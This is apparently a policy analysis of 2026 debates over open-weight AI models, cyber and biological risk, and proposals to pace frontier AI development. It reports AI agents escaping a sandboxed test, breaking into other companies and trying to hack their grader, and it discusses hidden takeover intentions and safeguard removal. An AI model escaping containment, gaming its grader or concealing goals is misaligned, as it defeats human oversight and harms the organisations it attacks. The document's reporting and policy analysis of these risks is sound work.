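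McGuire feared that American companies would be unable to justify spending billions on new models if rivals could copy the results. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) argues the opposite in a reply to Dean Ball, saying that if customers stop paying extra for frontier models, those models are not worth the price. That is persuasive when a rival has developed its own model, but less so when the cheap model exists only because somebody else paid for the expensive one, which is the usual argument for patents.

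### Anthropic's reply

Amodei responded for Anthropic on 27 July, writing that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good" and that banning American businesses from using them would not address either of his main fears.

He most fears that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it for conquest or repression. Open weights make no difference to this, and he thinks the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. He also fears that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the systems themselves will behave dangerously. He thinks open weights raise these risks, but that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so a ban would mostly protect companies like his from competition.

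Amodei wanted three other measures:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and should act against smuggling.
- It should deter industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers get better models out of the chips they have.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to undergo tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Weaker models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

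The reply does not explain what would happen to an open model that failed. A closed developer could respond to a bad result by adding filters or restricting its customers, but an open developer could only retrain the model or keep the weights private. Mandatory testing would therefore set a capability threshold for open release, though it would not ban open weights as a category. Amodei hopes that better training methods will let more open models pass, and mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separable modules.

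K3 shows how little testing achieves when nobody can enforce the result. British and American government testers examined the model, and on 23 July their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. Moonshot released the weights four days later. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) suggests making access to the American market depend on passing such tests. This would give a developer with American customers a reason to cooperate, but it would not stop anyone else from getting the weights. Amodei acknowledged that testing would have to be global to work and thought China might agree to limits on biological risks out of self-interest.

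The framework that the White House completed in August did not close this gap. It left out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, so officials had a review process only for models they could already withdraw.

### Zuckerberg's case for wide access

Zuckerberg made his argument in the Wall Street Journal on 28 July. According to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), he wrote that what matters about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is who will have access to it, and he called a balance of power "the foundation of safety". He published a longer version, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, on 10 August.

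There Zuckerberg asks readers to imagine that one person has a superintelligent lawyer and wins every case, right or wrong. If everyone has such a lawyer, he argues, justice works better than it does today. He reasons the same way about hacking. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone has one, people will use them to repair every system. George Hotz had argued in 2023 that competing AIs would keep one another in check, and Zuckerberg extends the idea to AI that escapes human control. He thinks the most dangerous outcome is for a laboratory to train a powerful model and keep it for itself.

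This argument fits court cases better than computer security. A court gives both sides time to prepare and hears them on equal terms. In computer security, an attacker chooses when to strike and needs only one flaw in one system, while the defender has to protect every system all the time.

Zuckerberg wants laboratories to give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, and provide engineers to help secure critical systems, so that defenders can start before the public gets the finished model. Many safety advocates also want defenders to have a head start, but they disagree with him about how long the public should wait. Zuckerberg thinks delaying American releases by even a month could give foreign developers the lead.

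Meta also promised to resume publishing weights. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that the company was releasing a model, Muse Glimmer, and would follow it with a version of Muse Spark 1.2. Opponents of SB 1047 had warned in 2024 that legal risk might persuade Meta to stop its open releases. Meta later paused them even though the bill had never become law.

### Attackers and defenders in cybersecurity

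The signatories and Zuckerberg expect wide access to help defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks the opposite is "at least as likely". By late 2026 there was evidence for both views.

Open models had helped defenders. Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself in July when OpenAI's models broke into it during an internal evaluation. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In August Z.ai published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects alongside its next model, GLM-5.3, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The programmer antirez argues that restricting strong models already hurts volunteers who maintain open-source software, because those outside the official access programmes miss bugs that a well-equipped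 attacker can find.

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were also discussing how easily they could use GLM-5.2 for their own purposes. Over a few days in late September and early October, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks. The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) cited public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The breaches did harm, but they don't show how much the model added to what a skilled attacker could have done with older tools.

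*Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists a result that helps explain why both sides can find support. Epoch's researchers found that GLM-5.3 could turn fixes for flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The corrected code is public before most users receive the update, so the openness that helps people find and fix flaws can also help attackers exploit them. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had signed the July letter.

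Attackers and defenders can both use AI to find a flaw, but defenders must also install the repair. A browser maker or cloud company can update millions of machines within days, while a hospital with old equipment may take months. Papadatos, a colleague of Siméon Campos at the safety group SaferAI, told The Next Web that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Wide access is therefore most likely to favour defenders where updates are fast and automatic.

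### Why biology is different

The equivalent of an update in biology is a vaccine or treatment that millions of people have to receive. Amodei fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. He writes that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid vaccines. Giving every doctor the same model would not speed up manufacturing and distribution much.

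Zuckerberg replies that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is less money in it than in cybercrime. Like Jeremy Howard in 2023, he would control the physical materials. He would also speed up approval of new treatments and change course if harmful cases emerge. Controls on materials are worthwhile whether or not developers release weights, but the plan to change course later has the same flaw as the letter's demand for demonstrated harm.

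Even so, the two men are closer on biology than on hacking. In his July essay, Zuckerberg wrote that wide access could solve many cyber problems, but that for biological risks, governments and other institutions should coordinate on deploying advanced models responsibly.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models by how long ago a closed model first matched today's best open one. Epoch AI and Britain's AI Security Institute have measured it, and the firm Lyptus Research has measured it for hacking, as The Decoder reported in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks.

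| Measurement | Gap |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability, May 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| The Decoder on Lyptus Research, hacking | 5.7 months |
| UK AISI, hacking, models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
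| UK AISI, hacking, models tested by July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The larger gap on private benchmarks suggests that public ones overstate open models' abilities, perhaps because developers can train models for questions they have seen. The figures for hacking do not show a clear trend. The British measurements suggest that the gap narrowed during the first half of 2026, but Epoch's later estimate is near the top of the British range.

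The danger from open models can grow quickly even if they stay the same number of months behind closed ones. Lyptus measured hacking ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, as timed on human experts, and found that this length doubles every 5.7 months. Since open models are 5.7 months behind, they can complete tasks about half as long as the best closed models can. In another 5.7 months, they will reach the level of today's best closed models.

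Kimi K3 was further behind in hacking than in its general scores. The British and American testers gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, running any code on the target, while the best closed models achieved it in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might be the reason. That would make sense if the American models that K3 learned from had refused to demonstrate such attacks.

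However, K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, which no open model had done in the institutes' earlier tests. The network had no active defenders, so the result does not mean K3 could break into a well-run company.

GLM-5.3 came closer to the frontier a few weeks later. By Z.ai's own figures, it scored 84.5% on finding known vulnerabilities, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. It was much weaker at building working attacks, scoring 54.4% against Mythos 5's 78.0%.

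### Worst-case tests and lasting safeguards

A normal safety test of an open model can mislead because it measures the model as its developer released it. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reported that Hugging Face hosted thousands of versions of advanced open models with every safeguard deliberately removed. A worst-case test instead measures what a model can do after a skilled attacker has altered it.

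OpenAI ran such a test before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. In biology it was at most slightly ahead of other open models. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

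This is a much better basis for a release than a test of refusals. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and it justified the release partly by comparing the model with existing open models, a baseline that rises with every release.

Other researchers have tried to make safeguards that survive tampering. In 2024 several groups trained models to resist later changes, but others soon defeated the best-known methods. In August 2025 a team including EleutherAI and the British institute had more success by leaving text about dangerous biology out of the training data, so that the models never learned it. The models withstood further training on 300 million tokens of such text, and the team found no loss in the other skills it measured. However, the models could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it.

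The team's models had 6.9 billion parameters, about 400 times fewer than K3, and nobody has shown that the method works as well on a model of K3's size. It is also poorly suited to preventing hacking, because much of the knowledge needed to attack software is also needed to repair it. The method looks most useful in biology, where defence is slowest, provided that developers everywhere adopt it.

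Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but these systems protect only its own service.

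### What a delay is worth

How much a delay helps depends on how long defenders need to prepare. Suppose an American laboratory finishes a model that is very good at finding flaws and gives it to defenders at once, and an equally capable open model appears six months later. The table shows how long attackers can use such a model before the defences are ready.

| Time defenders need | If the laboratory publishes its weights at once | If it keeps them private |
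|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months of exposure | None |
| 18 months | 18 months of exposure | 12 months of exposure |

If defenders need four months, holding back the weights solves the problem, and the laboratory could publish them in the fifth month without adding to the exposure. If defenders need 18 months, holding back the weights removes only a third of the exposure. A browser maker may need about four months. Hospitals may need 18, and defence against an engineered virus could take longer.

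If a foreign developer releases an equivalent model after two months, the exposure is two months in the first case and 16 in the second, however long the American laboratory waits. If the laboratory still withheld its weights after the foreign release, attackers could use the foreign model instead, and American users would have no domestic alternative.

Covering the full 18 months would require every developer able to build such a model to wait. Amodei therefore wants global testing and combines it with chip controls, which could lengthen the gap. If controls lengthened it from six months to eight, the longer exposure would fall from 12 months to ten. Z.ai's two-week delay would shorten that exposure by half a month.

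The example assumes that defenders have the closed model and attackers don't. A volunteer who gets no access until the open release has no head start, as antirez complains, and an attacker who steals the model or gets around its safeguards doesn't have to wait. Zuckerberg's plan to share unfinished models would help give defenders a head start if enough of them took part. Defenders who need four months, and who start two months before the model is finished, would be ready two months after it is finished.

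### The House chairmen's report

On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a report on their seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. It uses Airbnb, DoorDash (which had signed the July letter) and Anysphere (which makes the coding tool Cursor) as examples. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and that one assistant handles roughly 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. The article found no accusation that the companies had broken the law.

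The chairmen compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei, which small American phone companies bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove Chinese network equipment. The comparison is strongest on dependence, since Moonshot and its competitors could change their licences or stop publishing models once customers relied on them. It is weaker on how long removal takes, since the chairmen write that replacing a model can take months of work, whereas replacing network equipment took years. They are right, though, that altered and renamed copies of a model are harder to find than a radio on a tower.

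The chairmen also write that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. In September an American laboratory reported that Z.ai's newest model could build complete attacks at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release only five months earlier. In May, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they expected models of that level to be widely available within six to 12 months. Five months is also within the range that Britain's institute measured in July, so the new result departs less from earlier estimates than the chairmen suggest.

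*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarised the report's 12 recommendations. The chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, have the government evaluate them systematically, make companies list the AI components in their products, and create an American open-weight programme. In September, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) covered a bill that would also promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. After a summer of reports about a ban, prominent China critics in Congress had adopted the July letter's main request, for more American open models.

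A strong American open model would reduce dependence on Beijing but would not reduce misuse, because an attacker can alter an American model as easily as a Chinese one.

### A safety advocate's case for waiting

Some people who fear catastrophe from AI, including Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, do not want to oppose open weights now. Alexander said in August that he expects open weights to prove unsustainable, but thinks opposing them early would be very damaging politically and would fail.

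Alexander argues that open models are not what makes an AI takeover likely. Nobody, including the large companies, yet knows how to make the most advanced systems reliably safe, so the danger exists even without hobbyists. If the companies learn how, their safe models will be about six months ahead of the open ones and can help people prepare.

He expects warning signs before misuse becomes catastrophic. He thinks criminals will use open models to do billions of dollars of damage, and that governments will respond long before the internet collapses. He finds bioterrorism more frightening but notes that the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of non-state biological attacks is zero. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, and thinks even a small AI-assisted attack would lead governments to ban almost everything.

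He acknowledges the strongest counterargument, that bioterrorism is rare and AI improves fast, so perhaps nobody will attempt an attack while one would still be small enough to serve as a warning. A ban after the first attack would also come too late to recall the model the attacker used. An essay on LessWrong, *AI researchers and executives continue to underestimate*, disagrees with him about loss of control too, arguing that precautions inside companies such as Anthropic cannot contain that danger worldwide while open models are only six to 12 months behind.

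Alexander writes that people have to prepare for some dangers, including a takeover by a superintelligent AI, before they see any sign of them. An AI that meant to take over would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning, he argues, and research into making such systems safe could take years.

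## July to November 2026: the call to slow the frontier and the replies

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill and went looking for the answers. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research model got out through a previously unknown flaw and then used stolen login details. Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. Anthropic and Meta then reviewed their records and reported escapes of their own.

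The July incident hurt nobody and did little damage, but it showed that a leading developer could lose control of its models and not know it for days. In January, Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz had said that nobody had shown that any method of development produces a system that cannot be contained. The incident was not a counterexample, because Hugging Face's staff contained the agents.

Sam Altman had been among the best-known supporters of fast development. Axios reported that he called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that OpenAI paused its model training because of it. He then said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to protect itself against each new level of ability.

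### What the letter asks for

*Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter from AI company staff, appeared a week after the disclosure. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, and later passed 1,300. According to the Institute for Progress, the letter claims that companies are close to automating AI research, that doing so would bring serious risks, and that the option to slow down is a good way to deal with them.

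The signatories ask the US government to help develop the tools for a slowdown, not to start one yet. One tool would let outsiders check whether a data centre is training a new model or serving customers. The letter does not propose a speed limit, say what should trigger a slowdown or name who would decide.

This restraint helped the letter attract senior people. Besides Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, they included Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it as companies. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz reports that, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Musk's xAI was absent. The letter is therefore good evidence of what many leading researchers fear, but not of what most employees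 think. The Decoder noted that even the signatories disagreed with one another in their published comments.

### Amodei's case for slowing down now

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon's first post had 172 million views when Mok (2026) reproduced it in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*. On 12 September *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further than the July letter and called for a slowdown to begin.

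Amodei gives two reasons. First, he writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). Second, he is alarmed that the agents in July attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worries that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The July incident is better evidence of what such a swarm might try to do than of what it could do, since one company's defenders stopped the agents.

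His plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives an outside team, such as the research group METR, the same kind of access as employees. The team checks safety practices, reports incidents and examines how the company trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some agreements would need government support to be legal.
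3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei also explains why he had not supported a pause in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so he thinks extra time would have given researchers little to study. He compares studying those models to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thinks another year or two for that work could greatly reduce the danger. His reasoning supports making rules late as well as acting now, because it implies that a pause is more useful when models are closer to being dangerous.

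Amodei wants both talks with China and pressure on it. His essay repeats his July request for tighter chip controls and also asks Washington to crack down on Chinese use of data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic had argued elsewhere that a shortage of computing power holds Chinese laboratories back. A longer American lead would leave more time for a slowdown, so the chip controls fit the plan. But they also give Beijing a reason to distrust the offer of talks, and China's commerce ministry attacked the essay within two days.

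In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot stop alone but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter too. He adds that if AI did become powerful enough to outweigh those factors, nobody should assume the United States would still control it.

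Amodei kept to the plan in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legislation including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

### Sacks's reply

Altman agreed with Amodei in a post the same day and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. The blogger Manton Reece quoted the post under the title *Pacing the Frontier*. Musk also agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

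David Sacks told the companies to go ahead and slow down, but to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". The Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) quotes his reply at length and endorses it. Sacks thought an exemption from antitrust law would let the companies form a cartel, and that an approval process would displace product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause. He added that caution was good business anyway, because a company faces huge claims if its model enables a damaging cyberattack, and customers dislike models that behave unpredictably.

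Events that summer support part of this. OpenAI stopped training without waiting for a law, and Anthropic invited evaluators in. In April, Grace (2026) had asked in *An easy coordination problem?* why Altman, Musk, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis could not simply talk to one another and agree. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving went further than Sacks. He argued that the situation had become so dangerous that a laboratory should stop even if it was the only one, and that doing so would make it easier for others to stop.

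But a company can want a joint slowdown and still have good reason not to slow down alone. Suppose two companies each think their race carries a 10% chance of disaster. If one slows down alone, the chance falls to 9% and it loses half its customers to the other. If both slow down, the chance falls to 4% and neither loses customers. So before slowing down, the first company needs a promise from the second that it can verify. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, so Sacks is right that some versions of the plan would be a cartel. The economist Samuel Hammond suggested an agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which can shield companies from antitrust claims over government-approved cooperation.

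Sacks's point about liability holds for harms a company can pay for, but not for the ones Amodei fears most, because Shavell's work implies that a company has little financial reason to prevent damage beyond the value of its assets. Sacks was also right that the motive for slowing down need not be purely altruistic. Karpf, who favours regulation, pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. That is a reason to want someone other than the companies to set the pace.

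### Whether rivals would overtake

President Trump rejected the slowdown within two days of Amodei's essay. He said that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The Washington Free Beacon thought "global pacing" would mean giving up the American edge.

How long the United States could slow down before losing its lead depends on the size of the lead and on how much China's progress relies on American work. Suppose China is six months behind and advances at full speed while American developers advance at half speed. After 12 months, the Americans have made six months' progress and the Chinese have made 12, so the two are level. If American developers stopped completely, China would catch up in six months.

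*How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, puts the lead higher, at four to eight months. The group thinks China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. It adds that American companies cannot yet keep out a determined foreign government. China might therefore steal a superhuman system from an American developer that moved fast, while a slower developer could improve its security first.

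These arguments support a slowdown of months, with a way to end it if China comes close. Neither Amodei nor the AI Futures Project proposes an open-ended American halt, and these arguments do not support one.

### Accelerationists who would accept a slowdown

In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) sums up his position as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The line adapts a soldiers' saying, meaning that people who hurry make mistakes and lose more time than they gain.

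Accelerationists had reasons to take this seriously after the summer. OpenAI lost training time after the July break-in, and Anthropic's customers went without Fable 5 for more than two weeks over a disputed jailbreak. A worse accident could delay progress by years if, as Anton Leicht had warned, frightened politicians adopted whatever proposals were ready. But more careful work does not always slow progress. A better-secured test environment might have prevented the break-in with little effect on research.

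Dean Ball signed the letter. He had fought SB 1047 in 2024, and by July 2026 he was head of strategic futures at OpenAI. He did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but he thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one. In a later comment, which Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Ball said the slowdown he had in mind was temporary and would leave progress "much faster than even today's rate".

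This makes the disagreement with many accelerationists smaller than it looks. Ball wants to prevent a sudden jump in speed, and someone who expects no such jump would lose nothing under his limit. Hammond did expect one. He extrapolated the trend in release dates to roughly one new frontier model a day by January 2027, though he suspected that companies would keep most of them private by then. Public releases were still weeks apart in late 2026, so his extrapolation looks poor unless companies were keeping a great many models private.

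### Advocates who wanted more

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called the letter "decent by the standards of 2024". He objected that it opens with AI's potential when experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or over 90%. He wrote that a bridge would be closed immediately if engineers disagreed about it in that way. He also thought "security measures" and "oversight" would be useless against machines that could improve themselves beyond human ability.

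Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who signed the letter, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction at around 40%, but called the number very approximate. Thomas still thought the letter was close to the best one that so many people would sign. Mowshowitz agreed and defended its vagueness, arguing that people who disagree about the danger can all support getting ready.

In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg demanding that they pause at once. He quoted their companies' promises, including OpenAI's 2025 commitment to "halt further development" if a model reached a critical level of danger without strong safeguards. OpenAI had just declared that a model called Astra had reached that level. The company locked the model down but still planned to release it soon. The commitment left OpenAI to judge its own safeguards, which supports the argument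 of advocates who want outsiders to judge them.

Scher, Abecassis and other colleagues of Soares at the institute propose a more drastic plan, an agreement led by the United States and China to halt dangerous advances until development can proceed safely. It would restrict the scale of training and some kinds of research but leave today's safe applications available. Such a halt could last far longer than one by the United States alone without giving the lead to anyone, provided both governments could detect cheating.

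### Four ways to slow down

The AI Futures Project published its proposals about a week after the letter. They turn "pacing" into rules that an inspector could check:

1. **A temporary pause.** Companies would have to spend all their computing power on running existing models for customers, which would leave none for training. The group sees this as a stopgap that the government could impose with almost no preparation.
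2. **Fixed shares of computing power.** At least 70% might go to customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the safety work, including most of the code. A company that passed off other research as safety work would then be giving the results to its competitors.
3. **Older research assistants.** Companies could use AI for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule slows progress most when progress is fastest, so it would cost little if the sceptics about a sudden jump were right.
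4. **A ceiling on risk.** Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would cap it at, for example, 1% a month.

The group likes the fourth option best because it rewards a company for making its systems safer, while the others only limit speed. It is also the easiest to abuse, because an assessor's estimate is a judgement. Officials could press for a high estimate to punish a company they disliked, and the June letter to Anthropic makes that fear plausible. A rule on computing power treats every company alike.

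To illustrate the ceiling, the group supposes that AI would go from writing all of a company's code to outperforming the best human experts at nearly everything in 18 months. The chance of AI takeover would be 75% at full speed, and careful regulation would cut it to about 40%. Three companies each running a 1% risk a month for 17 months would together have about a 60% chance of avoiding disaster (0.99⁵¹), which matches the 40% risk target. But if the slowdown stretched the 18 months to 30, the ceiling would have to be closer to 0.6% a month to keep the total risk the same.

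The group calls its own ceiling "enormously high" and compares it with aviation, where regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It does not think the United States could get the risk much lower on its own without falling behind China.

Its members are confident that strict limits should begin once a company would rather fire all its human programmers than give up AI. Their median forecasts for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strict limits would already be useful, but all want to start with a mild trial, such as reserving 5–20% of computing power for safety research.

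### The cost of acting now

Acting now makes sense if it prevents more expected harm than it causes. Only harm that later action could not prevent counts in its favour, because governments that wait can still act after a warning. In lives, the test is:

P × (1 − w) × e × L > B + r × R

Here is a case for a slowdown lasting one year, with round numbers chosen to show the arithmetic:

| Quantity | Example | What people dispute |
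|---|---|---|
| P: chance of an irreversible catastrophe if nobody slows down | 5% | Andreessen says zero and Thomas about 40% |
| w: chance of a warning early enough for later action to work as well | 60% | Alexander expects warnings of misuse, but not of an AI takeover |
| e: share of the remaining risk that slowing now removes | 25% | The AI Futures Project's example implies 47%, while Soares thinks ordinary safeguards would fail |
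| L: lives lost in the catastrophe | 8 billion | Some advocates would add future generations |
| B: lives lost because AI's benefits arrive later | 2 million | Andreessen stresses this cost, while Ball expects fast progress anyway |
| r: added chance that a hostile government takes the lead | 1 percentage point | Trump fears losing the race, while the AI Futures Project sees about a year of room |
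| R: harm if it does, counted in lives | 800 million | Bauschard doubts that a lead in models would bring domination |

Slowing down prevents 40 million expected deaths (0.05 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 8 billion). It causes 10 million, of which 2 million come from delay and 8 million (0.01 × 800 million) from the race with China. On these numbers, acting now is clearly better.

Changing one quantity can reverse the answer. If the chance of a timely warning is 95%, slowing down now prevents only 5 million deaths, and it is better to wait. It is also better to wait if the slowdown adds six percentage points to the chance of a hostile lead, because the deaths it causes then rise to 50 million. Two people can therefore agree that AI carries a 5% risk of extinction and still disagree about whether to act this year.

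The July letter passes this test far more easily than a slowdown does. Building the tools delays almost nothing, so even a small chance of needing them would justify the work. Fist and Khan reach a similar conclusion in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress. They find evidence of rapid progress towards automating AI research but are less sure how much this will speed up AI or how dangerous it will be, and they recommend preparing anyway. Opponents reply that once governments have the means to slow AI down, they will use them too early and for too long. That possibility counts against building the tools, and its size depends mostly on who controls them.

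### What formal models add

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman modeled this choice in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology speeds up economic growth but may cause disasters, and society learns about the danger over time. The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster as the evidence improves. If the damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, it is best to adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly, because more is at stake while people are still learning.

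The result depends heavily on how people learn. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn simply by waiting. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that in a later model, faster adoption is generally the better choice when people learn by using the technology. In Amodei's experience, developers discover some of a model's abilities only after a million people have used it. Acemoglu and Lensman also study how widely businesses use a technology, so their model does not cover a system that escapes from a laboratory before anyone adopts it.

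In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom instead counts mainly what happens to people alive today, all of whom will otherwise die eventually. If superintelligence could cure ageing, a person with 40 years left might expect to live about 1,400 more years. Building it would then lengthen the average life as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 is about 40.

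Bostrom's assumptions can still justify delay. About 60 million people, or 0.75% of the world's population, die each year. If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, a year's delay is worthwhile on those assumptions whenever it lowers that chance by more than about 0.6 percentage points. For many settings of the model, he favours moving quickly to very capable AI and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it. The AI Futures Project also considers extra time most valuable late in AI development, when researchers have stronger AI to help them.

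His assumptions also change the worked case. If a year's delay causes 60 million deaths rather than 2 million, the total rises to 68 million deaths and waiting is the better choice. People who expect the most from AI therefore have the most to lose from delay, even if they also fear AI. Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations, and including them would strongly favour caution.

Gan's own model, published in November, compares taking computing power for safety research from customers with taking it from the development of better models. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 75%, the AI Futures Project's figure, extra safety research using computing power taken from customers cuts it to 51%. If the risk starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. In both cases, new capabilities arrive on their original dates, and the best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research lowered the risk by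 less than one additional percentage point. Customers would lose 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received over the 18 months.

An accelerationist could welcome that result, because most of the safety comes without a slowdown. But it assumes that research takes half of a company's computing power at the start, and that once the frontier is finished, companies can give customers all the computing power they had used for research. Gan found from one leading laboratory's accounts that at least 73% of its computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers, and at that level it is cheaper to take the extra computing power from capability research. The percentages also depend on guesses, which may be wrong.

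### Whether waiting has become costlier

Amodei's first reason for slowing down is a claim about speed, and two laboratories produced evidence on it that autumn.

METR examined internal data from Anthropic and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the gain probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Outsiders therefore have to take more of the estimate on trust than they should, although METR had no product to promote.

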